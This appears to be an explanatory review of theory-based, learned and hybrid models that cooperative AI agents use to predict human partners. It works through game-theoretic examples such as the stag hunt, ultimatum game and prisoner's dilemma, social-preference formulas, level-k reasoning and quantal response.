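# Theory-based and learned models of human partners for cooperative AI agents

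## What a model of the human partner is and why an agent needs one

A partner model is whatever an AI agent uses to predict the actions of the person it works with. The agent may be a robot that hands over tools, a car that merges into traffic, or a program that shares an on-screen task with its user. It needs the prediction because the right move depends on what the person does, and it often has to choose before it knows what that will be. The prediction can come from a theory of how people choose, a neural network trained on records of human behaviour, or a mixture of the two.

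The general idea is older than work on human partners. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes in part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goal, or its class of behaviour. Many researchers still call this "opponent modelling", even where nobody is an opponent, because much of the early work concerned chess and similar contests. Here, a partner model gives the probability that the person will take each available action, given everything that has happened so far. Assuming that the person always does the same thing after the same history would make planning easier, but it would not allow for the mistakes people make.

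### Games, policies and best responses

The vocabulary comes from game theory. A game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others choose, and a payoff is the number that measures how good an outcome is for one participant. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "at this junction, give way nine times in ten".

The agent's average payoff is u(π, σ) when the agent follows policy π and the person follows policy σ. The best response to σ is the policy π that makes u(π, σ) largest. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

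In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a good policy by trial and error, shifting towards the actions that bring more reward over time. In self-play, the agent trains with copies or past versions of itself. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit this method with producing programs that surpassed human experts at games such as Go and chess. Self-play is also practical, since copies are inexpensive and can play without rest.

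In all the approaches compared here, the agent predicts what the person will do and then plays a best response to that prediction. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) finds that response by placing the human model inside the simulated environment. The person's moves become part of how the environment behaves, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can train the agent. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction, uses planning instead. Its robot car searches for the sequence of actions that scores highest given the predicted human reaction, executes the first action, observes what the human driver does, and plans again. The planning step is the same whether the prediction comes from a theory or a neural network, so one kind of model can replace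 the other.

The prediction also has to cover how the person will react to the agent's own actions. A driver in the next lane may brake if a self-driving car starts to merge but keep going if it waits. A forecast of the driver's speed that ignores the car's plan would miss this difference, which the car needs in order to decide whether to merge.

### Why a mistake helps a competitor and hurts a partner

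Self-play also contains an implicit partner model, because the agent learns to respond to someone who behaves as it does. Go programs trained this way beat people comfortably, even though no person plays as they do. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two very small games in which the agent chooses left or right, and then the person also chooses left or right.

The first game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The agent plans for the worst case. It goes right, expecting the person to respond with left and limit its payoff to 3. If the person mistakenly goes right, the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because that branch contains the highest payoff in the game, 8, and it expects the person to choose it. The person makes a mistake again, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

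The same pattern holds for other numbers. In a zero-sum game, a cautious agent picks the action with the best worst-case payoff, so it gets at least that payoff whatever its opponent does. In a common-payoff game, an agent that trusts its partner to play perfectly picks the action with the highest possible payoff, and a partner who plays differently can only match or lower that payoff. A model of the other player is still useful in competition. Albrecht and Stone recount that researchers on game-playing programs recognised early that knowledge of an opponent's weaknesses could help a program do better than worst-case play. But a cautious competitive agent has a guaranteed minimum even without a model, while a cooperative agent that counts on a perfect partner has no such guarantee.

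Another problem, besides human error, is that two copies of an agent that train together can settle on conventions that work between them but that others don't understand. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. Trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. Carroll and colleagues expected such agents to do much worse with people than with each other, and tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*.

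Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) still start from the same problem in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without any practice together. They write that training purely in simulation overfits to artificial conventions, while large sets of human data are expensive to collect.

### Shared payoffs and mixed motives

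The second of the two small games is a common-payoff task, in which both players receive the same payoff. The agent and the person may fail to coordinate, but they cannot disagree about what they want. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places such games at one end of a range and pure conflict at the other. It places mixed-motive games, in which interests sometimes align and sometimes clash, in the broad middle. Two players with two actions each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest.

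An assistant whose goals exactly matched its user's would be in a common-payoff task with that user. The same assistant might also negotiate with a supplier, or share a road with drivers who have their own destinations. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" and argues that most real interactions are mixed.

In a common-payoff task, an agent often needs to know only how competent its human partner is and what habits they have. In a mixed-motive task, where there is something to divide, the agent also needs to know which divisions the person will accept. People reject offers they find unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off, and an agent that assumes everyone maximizes their own payoff will fail to predict these refusals.

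### The stag hunt

The stag hunt, a small game, illustrates most of the reasons an agent needs a model of its partner. Rousseau describes hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where each man does worst if he rows while the other sits idle.

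In the version used here, an agent and a person simultaneously choose between a joint task and a safe one. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Person chooses joint | Person chooses safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses joint | 8, 8 | 1, 3 |
| Agent chooses safe | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Strictly speaking, this is a mixed-motive game, because a player left alone on the joint task gets less than the other player. But it is close to a common-interest game, because both players like the same outcome best.

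Both matching pairs are equilibria. The agent should make the same choice as the person, whether joint or safe, so even perfect knowledge of the payoffs does not settle what to do. Communicating beforehand might settle it, but otherwise the agent has to rely on its prediction of the person's choice. Training in self-play would probably lead two copies of the agent to one of the matching pairs, after which the agent would in effect treat its partner's choice as certain.

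Let p be the probability that the person chooses the joint task. The safe task gives the agent a reward of 3 whatever happens. The joint task gives 8 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so its average reward is 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p. The joint task is at least as good on average when 1 + 7p ≥ 3, that is, when p ≥ 2/7, or about 29%.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Skyrms uses 4 for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for a hare, which puts the threshold at 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare should therefore hunt hare. With the payoffs in the table, the same hunter should hunt stag, because it yields an average of 4.5 rather than 3.

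A prediction error therefore matters only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the threshold, 2/7. Suppose the true probability is 90% and the model predicts 40%. The agent loses nothing, because it would join either way. If the true probability is 35% and the model predicts 25%, the error is a fifth of the size, but the agent plays safe and loses 0.45 on average. Whenever the true and predicted probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the agent's average loss is the difference between 1 + 7p and 3, where p is the true probability. The loss is at most 5 when the agent plays safe and the partner was certain to join, and at most 2 when the agent joins and the partner was certain not to.

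Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, make this argument more generally. They argue that a human model needs to be accurate about the aspects of behaviour that most affect whether the interaction succeeds, and can be rough elsewhere. A robot that helps someone make tea may need a good model of how people read its movements but no model of how they move their arms, whereas a robot that hands over dishes does need to model arm movements. They stress that finding out which aspects matter is a separate research question for each setting. A bad model may cause an awkward moment with a household robot, but a crash in an automated car. In a long task the agent also faces many choices, each with its own threshold, and nobody can list them in advance as one can for a table with four cells.

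The threshold of 2/7 applies to an agent that counts only its own payoff. An agent that maximised the sum of both payoffs should join once p exceeds 1/7, because it would also count the person's loss when the person is left alone on the joint task. Now suppose success on the joint task paid the agent 12 and the person 4, with everything else as before. The agent's own threshold would drop to 2/11, making the joint task more attractive to it. But the person would gain only 1 over the safe task and might also find the split unfair, so p would probably fall too. An agent that ignored how the person sees the payoffs could easily overestimate p.

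### From theory to data

The possible sources of p form a range. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes a similar range of ways to understand others, from more empirical to more theoretical.

Theory-based models, at one end of the range, take their form from a theory of human choice and use data only to set a few parameters. The theory might be that people dislike receiving less than others (inequity aversion), that they reason only a step or two about what others will do (level-k reasoning), or that they pick better options more often but not always (quantal response). The "theory of mind" model of Swamy and colleagues is also theory-based. It assumes that a driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as progress along the road and distance from other cars, and only the weights come from recorded driving. The best argument for such models is that they need little data and still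 give a prediction when the situation changes. For example, if the safe payoff rises from 3 to 6, the agent's threshold rises to 5/7. The person's choice will probably shift too, and a theory with payoffs in its equations gives a new p immediately.

Learned models, by contrast, use data to learn how people act in different situations, usually with a neural network. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the network to predict the actions that people took in recorded situations. The main attraction is that designers assume little about why people act as they do. The network can also pick up habits that no theory describes, if the records contain enough examples of them.

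Hybrid models combine a behavioural or game-theoretic structure with learned components. In *ElementaryNet* (2025), a neural network predicts what players do when they do not reason about others, and players modelled at explicit higher levels of reasoning can then best respond to that prediction. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu et al., 2024) uses a neural network to find where established theories fall short, then builds a new, interpretable model from the results.

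Some designs are hard to classify as theory-based or learned. The simulated partners of Simmons and colleagues are neural networks, but they learn without recordings of people. Their human-like traits come from reaction delays and perceptual limits that the designers took from published research, so they are closer to theory-based models. An agent can also learn what to do directly from interaction, without an explicit partner model. Swamy and colleagues include this model-free option in their comparison. Learning this way with real people takes a lot of trial and error, and those people bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

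### Four questions

An agent's designers want several things from a model of the human partner, so no single score can rank these models. Most disputes about them concern four questions.

1. How well does the agent cooperate? What counts is the payoff that agent and person reach together. As the 2/7 threshold shows, a more accurate model need not earn more.
2. How well does the model hold up in new situations? Designers fit a model on some situations and use it in others, a difference known as distribution shift. A network that has only seen a safe payoff of 3 may do anything at 6. A theory will at least give a reasoned answer, though it may be a wrong one.
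3. Can people read the model and check it? Markkula and Dogar have no objection to machine-learned models as such. Their worry is that such a model does not reveal which aspects of behaviour the interaction hinges on, and until someone has found that out, nobody can tell whether the model is fit for its purpose.
4. What happens when people adapt to the agent? Many models treat the person's policy as fixed, but people watch what the agent does and change their own behaviour. Take an agent that wrongly puts p at 20%. It plays safe, and a partner who had been willing to join gets 1 instead of 8. After a few rounds of that the partner plays safe too, and the prediction has become correct.

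## Building the partner model from theory: how people weigh the payoffs of others

When the joint task in the stag hunt gave the agent 12 and the person 4, the unequal split was a reason for the person to stay away that their own payoff does not capture. Economists represent such reasons with a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how much the person values it. In a model of social preferences, the score depends on the other player's payoff as well as the person's own. The agent scores each action open to the person and predicts that the person will take the highest-scoring one.

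Like other theory-based models, such a formula needs little data, because one or two numbers describe a person. It is also meant to capture why people choose as they do. Someone who turns down a split because they hate getting less than their partner should still hate it when the stakes, the rules or the partner change. In *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004) fitted a model to one negotiation game and wrote that it "should be immediately applicable to other games" where the same preferences matter, though they had not yet tried it.

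### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

The best-known formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. Experiments had found that people share fairly evenly in two-person bargaining but accept very uneven outcomes in competitive markets, and they asked whether one simple model could explain both. If a person earns x and the partner earns y, the person's utility is

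U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

A person who is behind loses α for each unit of the shortfall, and a person who is ahead loses β for each unit of the lead. When α and β are both 0, the formula describes the selfish player of standard game theory. In larger groups, the person compares their payoff with each of the others' and averages the penalties.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. Someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead does not care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the partner, because giving it narrows the gap by two dollars, which they value as much as the dollar they lose. At β = 1, a person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would be willing to give up a dollar to reduce the partner's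 payoff by 1.25 dollars, and some people in bargaining experiments do behave like that. They assume β is no larger than α because evidence suggests that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Ruling out a negative β excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but argue that they hardly affect the outcomes of the games they study.

### Refusing a bad offer

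In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a pie worth 1 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, and a selfish proposer who expects that will offer almost nothing. Real proposers offer more. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, 71% of offers were between 0.4 and 0.5, and fewer than 4% were below 0.2. Responders often refused low offers.

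Suppose the offer is below one half. The responder would end up 1 − 2s behind, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing is worth 0, because both players then have nothing and there is no gap. The responder therefore accepts when s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

A person with α = 0.5 accepts a quarter of the pie or more, and a person with α = 1 accepts a third or more. The threshold stays below one half however large α becomes, so everyone accepts an even split.

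Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution of α from the refusals seen in experiments, and one of β from the offers. The left and right halves of the table are separate, so a row does not describe one group of people.

| α | Share of people | Lowest offer accepted | β | Share of people | Best offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 0.25 | 30% | 4/9 |
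| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 0.6 | 40% | 1/2 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | – | – | – |

Suppose an agent that maximizes only its own share makes an offer to a stranger from this population. If it assumes the stranger is selfish, it offers almost nothing. Only the 30% with α = 0 accept, so the agent averages about 0.3. Everyone except the 10% with α = 4 would accept an offer of 1/3, which would earn the agent an average of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, so the wrong partner model halves its income.

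Overestimating α loses the agent much less than underestimating it. If the agent offers 1/3 to someone who would have accepted 1/4, it gives up 1/12 of the pie. It loses eight times as much if it offers 1/4 to someone who insists on 1/3, because the offer is rejected and the agent forgoes the 2/3 it could have kept.

### The same numbers in other games

The table can also be used to predict behavior in the lopsided stag hunt without new data. If the person is sure that the agent will join, joining gives the person 4 and the agent 12, which the person values at 4 − 8α. The safe task gives the person 3 and the agent 1, which the person values at 3 − 2β. Someone with α = 0.5 values joining at 0 and the safe task at 1.8 or more for every β in the table, so they choose the safe task. A higher α makes joining even less attractive, so only the selfish 30% with α = 0 join. An agent that assumed a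 selfish partner would therefore expect 12 but receive 4.3 on average. If the agent could offer an even split of 8 each, everyone in the table would join.

Fehr and Schmidt did the same kind of exercise with published experiments. In one market game, nine proposers compete for a single responder, who can accept only the highest offer. In all four countries where researchers ran the game, the responder was getting almost all the money within about six rounds. The formula predicts this for any α and β. No proposer can prevent an unequal outcome alone, so each would rather win the deal than let another proposer win it. People who refuse unfair splits in one game can therefore look entirely selfish in another without any change in their preferences.

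The fit is looser in public goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone but returns less to each contributor than they put in. By the final round, 73% of participants paid in nothing. When players could pay to punish each other, roughly 80% contributed everything. The table implies that 61% of groups of four contain people willing enough to punish for full cooperation to last. Fehr and Schmidt call this test "rather crude".

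The formula fails more plainly in the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other must accept the division. It predicts only gifts of nothing or half, yet in one experiment about 60% of dictators gave something in between. A penalty that grows faster as the lead widens would fix this, but its shape would also have to be fitted. All of these comparisons concern populations, so they don't show whether one person's α and β stay the same from game to game.

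### Why beliefs matter too

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does.

A person who expects the partner to cooperate gets 3 from cooperating. Defecting brings 5 but puts them 5 ahead of the partner, so it is worth 5 − 5β to them. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 5β, which means β is at least 0.4. But a person who expects the partner to defect gets −5α from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they defect whatever their α and β. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium even between two people with β = 0.6.

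Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives how confident a person has to be. If q is the probability they give to the partner cooperating, then with these payoffs they cooperate when

βq − α(1 − q) ≥ (1 + q)/5

For β = 0.6 and α = 1, q must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. With α = 4, it must be at least about 95%. A strong dislike of being behind raises this threshold because it makes being let down worse. An agent could know someone's α and β exactly and still mispredict their behavior if it had no idea what they expected it to do.

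If both players choose at the same time, an agent that wants only its own payoff loses nothing by assuming such a person is selfish, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the person does. The assumption lowers the agent's payoff when the agent moves first and the person sees the move. The person then doesn't have to guess what the agent will do, and anyone with β above 0.4 answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The agent therefore gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. But an agent that thinks the person is selfish expects to get 0 for cooperating, so it defects, and both players get 1 instead of 3.

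With a stranger from the table, who has β = 0.6 with probability 40%, cooperating first earns 1.2 on average, while defecting earns 1. The gain is small, and cooperating first fails more often than it works. Still, Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies in which people who moved first cooperated much more often than people who chose simultaneously.

### An agent that learned what people accept

Gal and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on people using Colored Trails, a board game in which a player enters a coloured square by giving up a tile of the same colour. Each player starts with four tiles on a 4-by-4 board. Reaching the goal square earns 100 points, each leftover tile earns 5, and a player who falls short loses 10 for each square still to go. One player proposes a swap of tiles and the other accepts or refuses, with no counteroffer. The game is much like an ultimatum game, except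 that the amount at stake changes every round and the players keep their original tiles if the offer is refused.

Their model scores a proposed swap on four features:

- the responder's own gain
- the two players' combined gain
- how far ahead of the proposer the responder would finish
- how much more the responder would gain from the trade than the proposer

The probability that a responder accepts a swap is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is a weighted sum of these quantities. Responders in the model therefore usually accept swaps they like but sometimes make mistakes, although distinguishing mistakes from preferences is a separate problem. Because people differ, the researchers fitted several types of responder, each with its own weights, and settled on two. The resulting model has nine free parameters, which they estimated from 192 games among 32 people. The agent then proposed the swap with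 the highest expected score for itself.

In the test, ten new people responded to proposals from the agent, from other people, and from two programs that followed standard theory. One program proposed the best swap for itself among those that left the responder no worse off, which is the right choice if responders are selfish. The other used the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' utilities. All four kinds of proposer faced the same 21 positions.

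| Proposer | Total points | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the social-preference model | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining program | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Program that assumes a selfish responder | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The agent earned 37% more than the program that assumed selfishness, a difference significant at the 5% level. It earned 18% more than people, but this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Gal and colleagues report no significance test for its comparison with Nash bargaining.

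In one position, the proposer would have 75 points without a deal and the responder 150. The program that assumed selfishness proposed 180 for itself and 155 for the responder, who refused, leaving the program with 75. The agent proposed 170 each, as the human proposer did, and the responder accepted, so the agent ended with 95 more points than the program.

The agent also learned to ask for favours. When it had 45 points and the responder had 170, it proposed a swap that would leave them with 70 and 150. The responder agreed and lost 20 points. The agent made this kind of request four times in the test and people consistently accepted, although the training data contained only one such case. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a β of about 0.44 or more would explain the favour, because the swap shrinks the gap from 125 points to 80. In the fitted model, however, both types of responder put some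 positive weight on finishing ahead, which this responder still would after the swap, so the same choice can fit either a dislike of being ahead or a liking for it.

The test was small, with ten people, and none of the four proposers used a model fitted to the same records without social theory. The result supports modelling social preferences over assuming selfishness, but a plain neural network might have done as well.

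### Agents with social preferences of their own

The agent in Colored Trails made fair offers only because people refuse unfair ones. In the ultimatum game, it would have offered a responder with α = 0.5 exactly a quarter of the pie, the share at which that person is indifferent between accepting and refusing. In a partner model, α and β describe the person, and the agent's own goal determines how it uses the prediction.

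Other researchers write the Fehr–Schmidt formula into the agent's own reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with groups of five simulated agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples stop growing back wherever the agents pick them all. Ordinary reinforcement learners did badly at both. Because rewards arrive at different times, each inequity-averse agent compared its running total of rewards with the other agents' totals, giving older rewards less weight.

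In Cleanup, when all five agents had a penalty for being ahead, two of them cleaned regularly and the group collected far more apples. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind could restrain the others by fining them, though the group lost a great deal to fines. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which they chose because these values helped the agents learn. No group in the Fehr–Schmidt table has such values. The experiments involved no people, and Hughes and colleagues describe the agents that dislike being ahead as "quite exploitable", which would matter with a human partner who did not share that preference.

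Two studies from 2026 examine assumptions in the formula that also affect its use as a model of people. One assumption is that payoffs are comparable. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) set up Harvest so that five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind and learned to stop moving. A version of the formula that measured each agent's rewards against its own range, among other changes, improved cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt could take an even split as the natural reference point because their subjects "enter the laboratory as equals". A person and a robot do not, and it is unclear what an even split between them would be.

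The formula also needs both players' payoffs, but an agent can't directly observe a person's. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) hid the other agents' rewards from each agent. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and then estimated what it would have earned in another's place. In Cleanup and a game called Escape Room, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards, though they collected less in a version of Harvest. In the main experiments, all agents earned rewards for the same events, so an agent could estimate the others' rewards well from its own experience. With a person who wants different things, the estimate would reflect the agent's values instead of the person's.

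### Altruism, reciprocity and intentions

The simplest alternative model is altruism, in which a person adds a fraction w of the partner's payoff to their own. This explains gifts in the dictator game but not refusals of positive offers in the ultimatum game. An altruist would never refuse such an offer, because refusing hurts both players.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the altruistic utility in Hashidate predicts that a person who puts a weight of w = 0.5 on the partner's payoff will help a known defector and exploit a known cooperator. With a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so w = 1/4 is enough for cooperation. With a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation requires w = 2/3. But in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, people who move second often return cooperation and almost never reward defection.

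Altruism may still be useful as part of an agent's own reward. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combined it with inequity aversion, a preference for equality, in two-agent Cleanup. In a hard version where the cleaning tool failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 with inequity aversion alone.

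Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a formula closer to Fehr and Schmidt's. In their formula, people compare their payoff with the group average. The two formulas are hard to tell apart when there is only one person and one agent. In a larger group, though, a cooperator who compared their payoff only with the average would be as willing to punish another cooperator as to punish a free-rider.

Rabin's theory of reciprocity departs further from all of these because people in it reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones, so their response to a split depends on why the partner chose it. A model based only on outcomes cannot represent this. Fehr and Schmidt themselves report an experiment by Blount that supports this objection. Responders demanded significantly more when a proposer had chosen the offer than when a random device had, although some refused unequal offers even from the device.

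Fehr and Schmidt reply that people usually judge intentions by how fair the resulting split is. A person who punishes bad intentions then acts as if they disliked getting less than their partner, and α can stand for either motive. They concede that α changes when offers are random, but expect it to stay the same across games in which partners choose deliberately. They also point out that Rabin's theory covers only two-player games with simultaneous moves. When applied to a prisoner's dilemma in which players take turns, it predicts that some people will cooperate even after their partner defects, but people almost never do this. Later versions of the theory avoid that mistake. A few experiments have found no sign that intentions matter.

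For an AI agent, the reply works only if people see its offers as deliberate. If people react to the agent as they would to a random device, an α estimated from games between people will be too high, and the agent will offer somewhat more than it needs to. If they resent a bad offer from a machine more than one from a person, the estimate will be too low, and the agent will lose some deals entirely. Gal and colleagues led their participants to believe that every proposer was human, so their experiment cannot show which is closer to the truth.

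## Building the partner model from theory: how far people reason and how often they err

The Fehr–Schmidt formula describes what people want but not what they expect from their partner. It also assumes that people always choose the option they value most, although everyone sometimes makes mistakes. Standard game theory handles both expectations and errors by assuming equilibrium, in which everybody correctly predicts what the others will do and nobody errs. People playing a game for the first time often fall short of this. Level-k models instead limit how many steps ahead people think, and quantal response models make their choices noisy.

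### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Nobody should pick more than 66.7, because two-thirds of the average cannot be higher than that. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than 44.4, and repeating this argument lowers the limit to 0, the only equilibrium.

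In level-k reasoning, people reason through only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, here picking at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level-0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level-1 and picks 22.2. A level-k player picks 50 · (2/3)^k.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. The first-round average was 36.7, and nobody picked 0. Almost half the picks were close to 33.3 or 22.2, with few in between, and no more than a tenth matched three or more steps of reasoning. When Nagel changed the fraction to one-half, the average fell to 27 and the picks clustered around the new values for one and two steps, 25 and 12.5.

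In the first round of the two-thirds game, an agent should have aimed for two-thirds of the average pick of 36.7, or about 24. The level-2 pick is much closer to that target than the equilibrium pick of 0. Over four rounds the picks fell steadily, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps, counted in later rounds from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

### A population of mixed levels

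In level-k reasoning, people who think further ahead have less accurate beliefs about a real group. For example, a level-10 player would pick less than 1 and lose, because they believe everyone else is level-9.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, avoid this by letting players recognise that others differ. The share of people who take k steps of thinking follows a Poisson distribution,

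f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A person who takes k steps knows the relative shares of everyone who takes fewer, but assumes that nobody else thinks as far as they do. They therefore believe that the share of players at step h, for any h below k, is f(h) divided by the sum f(0) + … + f(k − 1).

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. A two-step thinker believes that 40% of the others pick at random and 60% take one step, so they expect an average of 40 and pick 26.7, whereas a level-2 player would pick 22.2. A three-step thinker picks 23.9, against 14.8 for level 3. More steps lower the pick only to about 22, which is also the best pick against this population.

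Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a median of 1.3 and a mean of 1.6. In 60 estimates from other games, the median was 1.55 and half the values lay between about 1 and 2.2. They suggest 1.5 as a default for new games, but it can be far off for a particular group. The estimate was 1.0 for chief executives, 3.0 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists, and in one comparison it roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4. Even a good τ describes a population, so an agent cannot tell from it alone how far its own partner thinks, and a person may not think equally far in every game.

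In the stag hunt with payoffs of 8, 3 and 1, joining is the better reply to a partner who chooses at random, so everyone who thinks at least one step ahead joins. The only players who choose the safe task are half of the zero-step players, which makes p about 89%. With Skyrms's payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, hunting hare is the better reply, and the model predicts that only 11% will hunt stag.

The prediction also depends on group size. If the joint task needed three participants, two partners choosing at random would both join only a quarter of the time. Joining would then yield an average of 2.75, less than the 3 from the safe option, and the predicted share of joiners would fall from 89% to 11%. Camerer and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups end up in the worse equilibrium more often.

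The cognitive hierarchy model also explains how people can coordinate without talking. In a market-entry game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter closely matches the available room, and Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In the model, players who think further ahead enter when they expect the others to leave room and stay out when they expect a crowd. The model does badly in three games from one of the data sets, where people often chose an equilibrium action that no number of thinking steps leads to.

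### Noisy choice

In both models, everyone above the lowest level always picks the best option given their beliefs. Quantal response drops this assumption. In its most common version, the logit, a person choosing between A and B picks A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[U(A) − U(B)]))

where U is the average utility the person expects from each option. Gal and colleagues used the same curve for the chance that a responder accepts a swap of tiles. With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to e^(λU). The noise parameter λ runs the opposite way from its name: at 0 the person chooses at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

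Under this rule, people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their own payoff. With λ = 1, a person picks an option that is worse by 0.5 about 38% of the time, but one that is worse by 5 less than 1% of the time. If a mistake lowers the person's payoff a little and the agent's a lot, the agent should therefore expect to see it often. λ also depends on the units of payoff, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. A value fitted to a game played for cents therefore cannot be used unchanged in a game scored in points.

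Noisy choices and levels of reasoning are easy to combine in one model. Zhu and colleagues apply the formula k times, so that a level-1 player responds noisily to level 0, a level-2 player responds noisily to that level-1 player, and so on. They also try versions in which neural networks set the parameters for each game.

In the stag hunt with λ = 1, a level-1 player who faces a random partner values joining at 4.5 and the safe task at 3. The difference is 1.5, so they join with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. A level-2 player who expects a level-1 partner values joining at 1 + 7 × 0.82, or about 6.7, and joins with probability 0.98. The table shows the same calculation with Skyrms's payoffs.

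| Player | Probability of joining, payoffs 8, 3 and 1 | Probability of hunting stag, payoffs 4, 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Level 1 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Level 2 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Level 3 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Further reasoning strengthens whichever tendency level 1 starts with. An agent needs p to be at least 2/7 in the first game and at least 3/4 in the second, so it can choose well against this model in either game without knowing its partner's level. In both games, this depends on the assumption that level 0 is random.

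### Beliefs that match behaviour

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, model noisy choices without levels of reasoning. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose noisily and have correct beliefs about how noisily others choose. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe this as consistency between people's beliefs and the random choices that follow from them. Nash equilibrium also requires beliefs to be consistent with choices, but it assumes people choose without noise.

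For the first stag hunt, consistency means that the p each player expects must equal the p that the formula produces:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(7p − 2)))

With λ = 1 the only solution is about 0.993, the value that the level-k probabilities approach as k rises. With λ = 2 there are three solutions, near 0.03, 0.18 and 1. Two people who both expect the safe task will then mostly choose it and confirm each other's expectation. Requiring mutual consistency therefore brings back the problem of which equilibrium to expect. Level-k reasoning avoids this problem by assuming a starting point.

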